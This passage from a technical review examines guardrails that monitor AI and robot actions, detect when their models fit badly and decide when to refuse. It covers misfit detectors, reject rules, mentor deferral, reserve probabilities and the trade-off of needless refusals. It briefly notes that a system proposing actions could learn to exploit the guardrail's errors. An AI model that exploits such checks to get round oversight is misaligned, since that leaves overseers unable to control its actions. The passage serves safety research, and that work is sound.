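A low $\beta$ can change a robot's actions directly if the robot uses it to forecast what a person will do. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, did this for a small flying robot that shares a room with someone walking. The model assumes the walker heads for a known goal by a short route. If the walker deviates, $\beta$ falls and the forecast spreads over more of the room. The planner rejects any point on its route where the estimated chance of collision exceeds 1%, so with a wider forecast it usually has to leave more space.

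For example, suppose the walker takes one-metre steps towards a distant goal. A step to the side makes the trip about one metre longer, and a step backwards two metres longer. The probability of a step to a given side is about 0.005% if $\beta$ = 10 and 25% if $\beta$ = 0.05. If both values start out equally probable, one sideways step makes the low-confidence value, $\beta$ = 0.05, about 5,500 times as probable as the other.

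A long record of normal behaviour would delay this response. After ten straight steps, the odds favour high confidence by about 640,000 to 1, and one sideways step would reduce them only to 116 to 1. Fisac and colleagues therefore move the probabilities of the different $\beta$ values back towards equality over time, which gives old observations less weight.

They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated robot. They compared the adaptive forecast with two that kept $\beta$ fixed, one at 10 and the other at 0.05.

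| What the robot's model lacked | Smallest distance from the walker | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| A coffee spill that people walked around | Larger with the adaptive forecast | Shorter with the adaptive forecast |
| One of the walker's three goals | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with the adaptive forecast |

So the adaptive forecast increased the distance for only one of the two missing factors. Distance is also only a proxy for harm, and the recorded walkers could not react to the robot.

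In the spill test, the robot with permanently low confidence came closer to the walker than the adaptive one did, possibly because a very wide forecast can keep the estimated risk at each location below a fixed threshold. If the forecast treated the walker as equally likely to be anywhere in the 3.66-metre-square flying area, the chance of finding the walker in any given 30-centimetre square would be 0.7%. A planner with a 1% limit could then fly straight through. The real planner adds a margin for flight errors, which raises this figure. More uncertainty makes a system more cautious only if it raises the estimated risk of the action being considered.

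The early systems were slow and handled at most two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that simulates many possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor. It produces 125 forecasts a second, about 300 times as many as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor, and it let a real robot move among several people. In the paper's example, the route planner penalises a position only when the chance of collision reaches 10%, a much looser limit than Fisac and colleagues' 1%.

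### Detecting when a learned world model no longer applies

Many newer robots and game-playing agents rely on a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. It has no list of goals that an engineer can inspect, so researchers look for signs that it is predicting outside the range of its training data.

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 2025, built a detector with no threshold to tune. Let $z$ be the network's internal description of the scene, $x$ the current image, $h$ the history so far and $h_0$ a blank history. The detector raises an alarm when this inequality fails:

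$$\mathrm{KL}[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h)] \le \mathrm{KL}[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0)]-\mathrm{KL}[p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0,x)]$$

The left side, a form of Bayesian surprise, measures how much the image changes the description the network had predicted from history. The right side measures how much the image helps a network that has no history. The left side is small in a familiar setting. After an unexpected change, it tends to jump, while the right side shrinks.

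Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in video games, grid puzzles and robot simulations, then changed the rules to test a new detector of such changes. Its false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment, while an older detector averaged 31% in the Atari games and 28% in the robot simulations. The new detector responded almost immediately when the cars in a road-crossing game became invisible. It took 90 to 113 steps to respond when the researchers changed the damping of a four-legged robot's movements, and its scores in that test separated normal from changed conditions hardly better than chance.

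The detector can also react to harmless gaps in training. In one puzzle, an agent had always walked from left to right and had rarely seen the back of a door. The detector flagged that view as a novelty, but the change the researchers had made was to a goal, which no longer worked. The detector's accuracy rose from 49% to 91% after the researchers trained the agent from both sides. Zollicoffer and colleagues did not study what an agent should do after an alarm.

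Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, connected the alarm to a fallback action. Their system, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree:

$$u=H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k\Big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(f_k)$$

where $f_k$ is the forecast of network $k$ and $H$ is a version of entropy. Subtracting the average entropy removes ordinary randomness that all the networks expect. (It also means that a mistake they all share produces no alarm.) UNISafe treats any transition with a high $u$ as a failure, along with the failures it learned from data. It then looks ahead and overrides an action if that action could lead to a situation from which failure is unavoidable. The threshold for $u$ comes from held-back familiar data, which limits how often familiar transitions count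 as failures.

The first test of UNISafe used a simulated car and training data that never included a forbidden region. UNISafe correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe states, but raising its threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%. A detector that used only the predicted state, not the action leading to it, recognised 56% of unsafe states. Such a detector can miss danger because a world model can predict a familiar-looking state after an unfamiliar action. In another example, the model predicted that the car would enter an unfamiliar danger zone and then jump to a safe place.

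In the second test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results are from 1,000 starting positions.

| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and network disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
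| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding disagreement cut failures by a third without reducing successes, although the filter intervened about five times as often. The version in the last row, which did not separate ignorance from ordinary randomness, prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 movements that had toppled a real Jenga tower, and the tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures. They give no guarantee against failure, and they assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance occurs.

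A planner can instead penalize unfamiliarity. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained a second network to reconstruct states from the training data, and added its reconstruction error, times a weight, to the score the planner minimizes when choosing movements. When a simulated robot arm moved grains, rope and cloth into target shapes, the average error in the final shape fell by 7% for grains, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. These figures use the best weight for each task, and each average covers only five scenes. With a weight of 0.125, the error for grains was 8% higher than with no penalty. The study measured success at the task, not harm, and its detector examined only predicted states, the approach that performed poorly in the car test.

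### Warning that fast Bayesian inference has left its training data

Amortized inference uses networks trained on simulated data. When real data are unlike any simulation, the assumed model may be wrong, and the network may also fail to compute the posterior that this model implies. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for such inference, says the output may then no longer correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

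*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) adds an alarm to this process. A first network compresses each data set into a few numbers and is trained so that these summaries follow a standard bell curve for simulated data. The alarm goes off when the maximum mean discrepancy between the summaries of real and simulated data exceeds a threshold set to give 5% false alarms.

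The number of summaries determines what the test can detect. Two summaries are enough to estimate two averages from bell-curve data. With two, the test detected a wrong prior but missed a wrong amount of noise, which it detected with four. When the noise was wrong, the network with two summaries stayed close to the exact posterior, while the network with four made larger errors. Schmitt and colleagues see a possible trade-off between sensitivity to misfit and robustness. But they measure error against the exact posterior under the assumed model, which may itself be far from the truth. A guardrail limited to two summaries for robustness would miss the wrong amount of noise and keep using the wrong model.

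They also tested an epidemic model with 192 summaries by simulating outbreaks from three altered versions.

| Difference from the assumed model | Detected from one outbreak | Detected from five |
|---|---|---|
| No effect of public interventions | 99.8% | about 100% |
| No model of how cases are reported | 78.9% | about 100% |
| No "carrier" stage of infection | 63.1% | about 100% |

Germany's real COVID-19 figures for March and April 2020 passed the test, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because the figures cover only one outbreak, and with one outbreak the test missed the difference in the carrier stage 37% of the time.

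They suggest analysing the flagged data with a slower, more accurate method. This would correct a network's mistake but would not supply a missing hypothesis. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) goes further by using unlabelled real observations to learn how the simulator differs from reality and adjusting the posterior. For a guardrail, this correction would need enough real data from the conditions in which harm might occur.

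### What the studies measured

The studies measured different things, so their results cannot show which method is best.

| Study | Detection | False alarms | Effect on the task | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobu and colleagues | No rate given | No rate given | No significant loss when the feature was present | Not measured |
| Fisac and colleagues | No rate given | No rate given | Equal or shorter travel time | More distance in one of two cases |
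| Zollicoffer and colleagues | Delay of 0 to 113 steps | At most 1% | No response tested | No response tested |
| Seo and colleagues | 95% of unsafe states (car) | 7% of safe states (car) | Timeouts rose from 1% to 8% (blocks) | Failures fell from 30% to 20% (blocks) |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 63% to 99.8% from one outbreak | 5% | No response tested | No response tested |

Only Seo and colleagues measured both failures avoided and tasks left unfinished in the same runs, so their block experiment is the best evidence here that a misfit signal can make a machine safer without leaving too many tasks unfinished. However, the evidence comes from one simulated task.

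In nearly all these tests, the researchers chose what the system would lack: a feature, a coffee spill, a goal, a forbidden region or a stage of infection. Knowing what was missing let them measure detection, but they may also have chosen factors that their method was likely to notice. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they developed their methods before they found the Atari and robot environments used in the tests. The Jenga test came closer to an unplanned danger, since most of the ways a tower can fall were absent from the training data. But the researchers still knew that the danger was a falling tower, and had included 90 failed attempts in training.

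We can't apply any of these detection rates to factors that nobody planned. If a system caught all of 20 planted faults, and those 20 were a random sample of the faults that occur in use, we could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than 14% of such faults. But nobody has a list of those faults to sample from. A separate team could reduce the designers' bias by planting faults without telling them, but the test would still cover only faults that someone had thought of.

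## When every sampled hypothesis fits badly, which actions should be refused?

A misfit alarm shows that the guardrail's hypotheses are poor, but not which actions are dangerous. The designer still needs a rule that uses the alarm and the harm estimates to decide whether to refuse each action. The rules below are ordered roughly from least to most cautious. At the chemical plant, where alerts arrive at 9 a day and the guardrail's hypotheses include only rates of 1, 2 and 3, the guardrail would still approve the increase in reactor output under several of these rules.

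### Weighing the cost of refusing

The classic rule for abstention comes from a 1970 paper by Chow on pattern recognition. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains, Chow gave abstention a fixed cost and showed that a program should abstain whenever the expected cost of answering is higher. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes. If a wrong answer costs 1, abstaining costs $c$ (less than one half), and $p$ is the probability of the positive class, the program should

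$$\text{answer "positive" if } p>1-c,\qquad \text{answer "negative" if } p<c,\qquad \text{otherwise abstain.}$$

With $c$ = 0.2, the program answers only when its confidence is above 80%. It makes the same decision at 88% as at 96%.

Let $L$ be the loss from harm and $R$ the loss from a refusal by the guardrail. Approving an action with harm probability $p$ has an expected loss of $pL$, so approval is better than refusal when $p<R/L$. The threshold $C$ is therefore the ratio $R/L$, and a threshold of 1% implies that harm is 100 times as bad as a refusal.

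Chow's rule guarantees the lowest expected loss only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds could correct errors an engineer has already measured. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) writes the optimal rule in terms of the relative entropy between the estimated class probabilities and the true ones. A guardrail that lacks the true hypothesis cannot compute that entropy. At the plant, Chow's rule approves the action because 0.5% is below 1%.

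### Refusing after a failed check

A designer can add a second condition, that the hypotheses pass a check of fit:

$$\text{approve } x \text{ only if}\quad p_{\text{check}}\ge a \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{i\in I^\alpha}P(H\mid D,i,x)\le C$$

If the true hypothesis is among those held and the check is calibrated, the check needlessly blocks the guardrail with probability at most $a$. The "none of these fits" test extends that limit to the system's whole lifetime. Neither is guaranteed to detect a missing hypothesis, because the chance of detection depends on which hypothesis is missing.

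When the check fails at the plant, the guardrail refuses to order spare parts as well as to raise the output, because the check examines only the record, whatever the proposed action. An engineer could instead block only the actions whose harm estimates depend on the feature the hypotheses fit badly. A misfit in the alerts would then block changes to the reactor but not deliveries. The engineer would have to decide which actions to block without relying on the hypotheses, since a model that is wrong about the alerts may also be wrong about what they affect.

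### Widening the credible set as fit worsens

A gentler response to misfit is to consult more hypotheses. The guardrail could, for example, multiply $\alpha$ by the p-value of the check:

$$\alpha' = \alpha\,p_{\text{check}}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ can only add hypotheses to the credible set, so the harm bound still holds wherever it held before.

Suppose "2 alerts a day" gave the output increase a 30% chance of harm. Its posterior after 27 alerts is 0.04%, so a guardrail with $\alpha$ at 1% would exclude it. The p-value of one in a million lowers $\alpha$ to 0.00000001, so the hypothesis enters the set and the guardrail refuses the increase. $\alpha$ has to keep shrinking as the data accumulate, so dividing it by a fixed number would not work for long. After 30 days with nine alerts each, the posterior of "2 alerts a day" is below $10^{-34}$, but the p-value has fallen to about $10^{-52}$,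 which makes $\alpha$ small enough to keep the hypothesis in the set.

With the plant's actual harm estimates, widening the set of hypotheses doesn't change the guardrail's decision. It still approves the action, because the risk is at most 0.5% under every listed hypothesis.

### Answering only when the answer is known

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, set a stricter standard, called KWIK after the title. For each input, a learner must either give an answer within $\varepsilon$ of the truth or reply "I don't know" and then observe the outcome. Two conditions must hold over the whole run:

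$$P(\text{any answer is off by more than } \varepsilon)\le\delta,\qquad \text{number of "don't know" replies}\le B(\varepsilon,\delta)$$

They must hold even if an adversary picks the inputs. This suits a guardrail, which does not choose the actions it has to judge.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses repeatedly between three routes. It has travelled only the middle one, which costs 13. Ordinary regression on those data estimates that the top route costs 14, so the agent never tries it, although it really costs 12. A KWIK learner instead detects that the data do not determine the top route's cost.

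The simplest KWIK algorithm works for a finite list of hypotheses and data without noise. It keeps every hypothesis that has fitted all the data so far, makes a prediction if they all give the same one, and otherwise replies "don't know". The outcome it sees after each "don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a list of $N$ hypotheses produces at most $N-1$ such replies. Suppose a bar has ten regulars, and one of them always starts a fight when he is there unless a certain other regular is there too. There are 1,024 possible groups of customers but only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the algorithm can predict fights after at most 89 "don't know" replies. If no hypothesis survives, the truth was not on the list, and this can't be a false alarm because data without noise never eliminate the true hypothesis.

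Noise makes the standard expensive. To learn a single probability to within $\varepsilon$, the learner needs

$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

observations, which is about 18,400 for an accuracy of one percentage point with 95% confidence. Some problems are also exponentially harder under KWIK than for a learner that may guess and be corrected.

A guardrail has the further difficulty that it does not see the outcome of an action it refuses, whereas a KWIK learner observes the outcome after each "don't know".

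The accuracy guarantee also assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list. All three of the plant's hypotheses put the risk below 1%, so a guardrail that answered whenever its hypotheses agreed would approve the action even if all three were wrong. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relax the assumption by allowing the hypotheses some error, and find that learning can become substantially slower even in simple problems.

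### Planning for the worst and deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that is cautious about its own actions. It ranks its models of the world by posterior and takes the top ones until they hold more than a share $\beta$ of the probability. It then follows the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case over this set $\mathcal M^\beta$:

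$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^\pi$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. The agent can also let a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, choose the next action. It does so when a sampled estimate of what the mentor could achieve beats its own worst case by a random margin, or when all its options have a worst case of zero.

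Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event $E$ within a chosen limit on computational complexity, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior of the true model $\mu$. The proof uses a second model, with prior $c_E w(\mu)$, that makes the same predictions as $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Data from before $E$ therefore cannot change the ratio of their posteriors. If $\beta$ is high enough, the second model stays in the set, and the worst-case reward from causing $E$ is zero. The agent then either chooses something else or defers.

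So this agent is protected by the hypotheses that no test on past data can rule out, even though such hypotheses hid the danger of heating the reactor. Nobody has to think of a second reaction above 80 degrees, as long as the model class includes a model in which exceeding 80 degrees is disastrous, whatever the reason.

That protection requires extreme pessimism and a very large class of models that includes the true one. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and the twin takes ten extra bits to describe, so that $c_E$ is 1/1,024, limiting the probability to 5% requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring tends to zero, but they don't show how long this takes or offer a practical algorithm. A version that held only the plant's three rates would have no twins, and its worst case would be the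 same 0.5%.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the idea to a program that imitates a person. The program gives each action the lowest probability that any of its top models gives it, and uses whatever is left over to ask the person:

$$\theta = 1-\sum_a \min_{\pi'\in\Pi^\alpha}\pi'(a)$$

where $\Pi^\alpha$ is a credible set of models of the person. Suppose one model has a plant operator opening a valve 70% of the time and closing it 30%, and another says 50% each. The program opens the valve with probability 50%, closes it with probability 30%, and asks the operator the remaining 20% of the time.

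In a toy example, the program had 531,441 models of a travel agent who chose restaurants for demanding clients. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever left. The theorem that limits such requests is far looser, bounding the expected sum of $\theta^3$ at about $2\times10^{50}$ for this example. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the requests can stay manageable, though it is small. Cohen and colleagues name two main weaknesses of their results: the true model of the person must be on the list, and someone must choose $\alpha$ well.

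If all the top models agree on the probabilities, $\theta$ is zero and the program makes no queries, even if all those models are wrong. A rule for handling missing hypotheses therefore needs to trigger caution based on something other than disagreement among the models.

### Reserving probability for missing hypotheses

The guardrail could set aside a probability $e$ for the possibility that the true hypothesis is missing, and assume that the action would then certainly cause harm. If $m$ is the largest harm estimate among the sampled hypotheses, then

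$$P(\text{harm})\le(1-e)\,m+e$$

The action passes if this is at most $C$, which means that

$$e\le\frac{C-m}{1-m}$$

With an estimate of 0.002 and a limit of 0.01, $e$ must be below about 0.008.

| Largest sampled estimate | Largest $e$ at which the action passes, with a limit of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2% | 0.80% |
| 0.5% (raising the reactor's output) | 0.50% |
| 0.9% | 0.10% |

Once $e$ exceeds 1%, the guardrail refuses everything, even actions that are harmless under every sampled hypothesis, because the rule applies the same worst case to every action. An engineer can often improve on this by using physical limits to find $r$, the highest chance of harm an action could have under any explanation. The bound then becomes $(1-e)m+er$. A small-scale test with an $r$ of 10% and an $m$ of 0.2% passes as long as $e$ is no more than about 8.2%. When every hypothesis fits badly, the guardrail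 should therefore first refuse the actions whose worst case nobody can limit.

### Where could the reserve come from?

A search like Xu's estimates the total probability of the hypotheses that the sampler missed. But even the larger search was off by 0.006 for a perfect sampler, which would use up most of an allowance of 0.008. The search also cannot measure what the prior excludes.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio calls missing hypotheses "the really serious danger". Including wrong hypotheses is less worrying, because they only make the system too cautious. Bengio suggests having the system consider all the theories humans have written down, so that it would miss only those that people have missed too. This should reduce $e$, but it does not give a value for it.

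Engineers could review past cases to estimate how often the correct explanation was missing from the hypotheses held at the time. To be 95% confident that this rate was below 0.8%, they would need 373 independent cases in which it was never missing. Those cases would also have to resemble the proposed actions, and novel actions are the least likely to have precedents. The system proposing actions may also learn to exploit the guardrail's errors, which would make the past rate an underestimate.

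So for hypotheses outside the prior, the value of $e$ is a judgement. Writing it down at least lets others dispute it, whereas a guardrail without a reserve sets $e$ to zero.

### Most alarms will be false

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 involves a missing explanation, and a misfit alarm detects 90% of these cases with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 actions:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
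| Explanation missing | 90 | 10 |
| Explanation included | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or 1.8%. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%.

The guardrail should still take alarms into account. The calculation raises the reserve from 0.1% before the check to 1.8% after an alarm, and lowers it to 0.01% if there is no alarm. The action with an estimate of 0.2% and a limit of 1% needs a reserve below 0.8%, so the guardrail refuses it after an alarm and approves it otherwise, even though more than 98% of those refusals are needless.

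The alarm changes the guardrail's decision on this action only if the initial reserve is between about 0.045% and 7%. With a smaller reserve, the guardrail approves the action despite an alarm, and with a larger one, it refuses even without an alarm.

The verdict also depends on the assumption that a missing explanation makes harm certain. If a missing explanation meant a 20% chance of harm, as with the output increase at the plant, the total risk after an alarm would be about 0.55%, and the action would pass.

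For missing hypotheses that fit all the past data, a designer should keep a separate reserve that passing a check never reduces.

Refusing only when a second check also raises an alarm can make refusals more accurate. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, 81 real alarms and about 250 false ones remain, so about a quarter are real, but nine more real cases are missed. Two checks on the same record would probably share some errors, which would reduce the gain.

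### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses to caution in a simulation based on a bandit, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each of the ten arms has ten random yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average payout is the number of paying features it has, and individual payouts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The guardrail starts by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists.

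If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends in a death. The limit is roughly the best arm's average reward, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. Otherwise, the episode ends after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and tried several values of the threshold $C$.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
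| Uses the true hypothesis | Near zero at small $C$, frequent at $C$ = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None at small $C$, frequent at larger $C$ | Generally lower than with the true hypothesis |
| Highest estimate in the credible set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Frequent | Rises with risk at first, then starts to fall at $C$ = 0.1 because of early deaths |
| Highest estimate in the credible set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
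| Estimate from the hypothesis with the highest posterior times harm probability | Few | Low |

With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the cautious rule did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore does not show that taking the worst case gives a better trade-off than averaging. To guarantee the harm bound with 95% probability here, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005, which is well within the range where the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

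Even the guardrail that used the true hypothesis allowed many deaths at $C$ = 0.1, because the threshold applies to each action separately. A 10% risk repeated 25 times gives a 93% chance of death. In a separate test, the cautious rule with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated the danger of arms whose true chance of exploding was 50%.

The experiment does not test misfit alarms or reserved probability, because the true list was always among the 1,024 hypotheses. A follow-up could delete the true list before each episode. Each of the nearest remaining lists would differ from it in one feature, so its predicted average payout would be off by 1 for about half the arms. If the limit is one standard deviation above an arm's true average, the arm has a 16% chance of exploding, but a hypothesis that puts the average 1 lower would put that chance at 2.3%. The follow-up could measure how many deaths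 each rule prevents and how much it reduces reward.

### LawZero's comparison with abstaining

The withholding rule in the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues comes from LawZero, a research nonprofit that Bengio co-leads. A trained predictor $Q$ estimates the probability of a harmful event $H$ with and without the answer, and a guardrail withholds the answer if

$$\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{abstain})\ge\kappa,\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

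where $\kappa$ is a margin that the designer chooses.

The rule measures the relative increase in the odds of harm, as a difference in log-odds. With a margin of 0.5, the guardrail withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, a difference of 0.69. It releases an answer that raises the probability from 10% to 14%, a difference of 0.38, although this adds 40 times as much risk. Small increases can also accumulate. Ten answers that each add 0.4 would raise the risk from 0.1% to 5%, so Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the system's whole deployment.

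They state that the safety their paper provides is relative to the posterior, not to the true world. If the correct hypothesis is missing from the posterior, its prediction of harm is missing from both sides of the comparison, so a disastrous answer can show almost no increase in predicted harm. A conservative margin allows for errors in the predictor's estimate of the posterior, but not in the posterior itself. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not by itself cover misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. Approving a dangerous action because nobody included the right hypothesis would normally be an honest mistake.

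### Is refusing safe?

The withholding rule assumes that doing nothing is the conservative choice. Bengio and colleagues write that situations where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail for actions needs a conservative default to fall back on.

Suppose the pressure in the plant's vessel is 64 bar and rising, every sampled hypothesis fits the recent data badly, and the AI system proposes to open a relief valve. A guardrail that refuses all actions after an alarm would leave the valve shut while the pressure approached 66 bar.

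Reserved probability does not solve this problem if the guardrail applies it evenly. Let $m_x$ be the largest harm estimate for the proposed action and $m_0$ the largest for the fallback. If missing hypotheses could make either one disastrous, the difference between the two bounds is

$$\big[(1-e)m_x+e\big]-\big[(1-e)m_0+e\big]=(1-e)(m_x-m_0)$$

The reserve cancels, so the option with the lower sampled estimate still wins. Misfit favours the fallback only if evidence that does not depend on the failed hypotheses supports the fallback's safety. For example, if operators had used a shutdown procedure 3,000 times without an accident, they could be 95% confident that its risk was below 0.1%, provided that current conditions were similar. The designers of the robot that overrode unfamiliar movements similarly assumed that it started in a safe and familiar state.

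If the fallback is a person, the design should specify what that person does. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise that an agent's sequence of actions is dangerous, even if the mentor would never take those actions, so in their design the mentor chooses the action instead of approving the agent's choice. At the plant, an operator who takes over the reactor is a safer fallback than one who only decides whether to allow the AI system's plan. The operator also needs enough time, and if the system proposes 1,000 actions a day, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 50 needless handovers.
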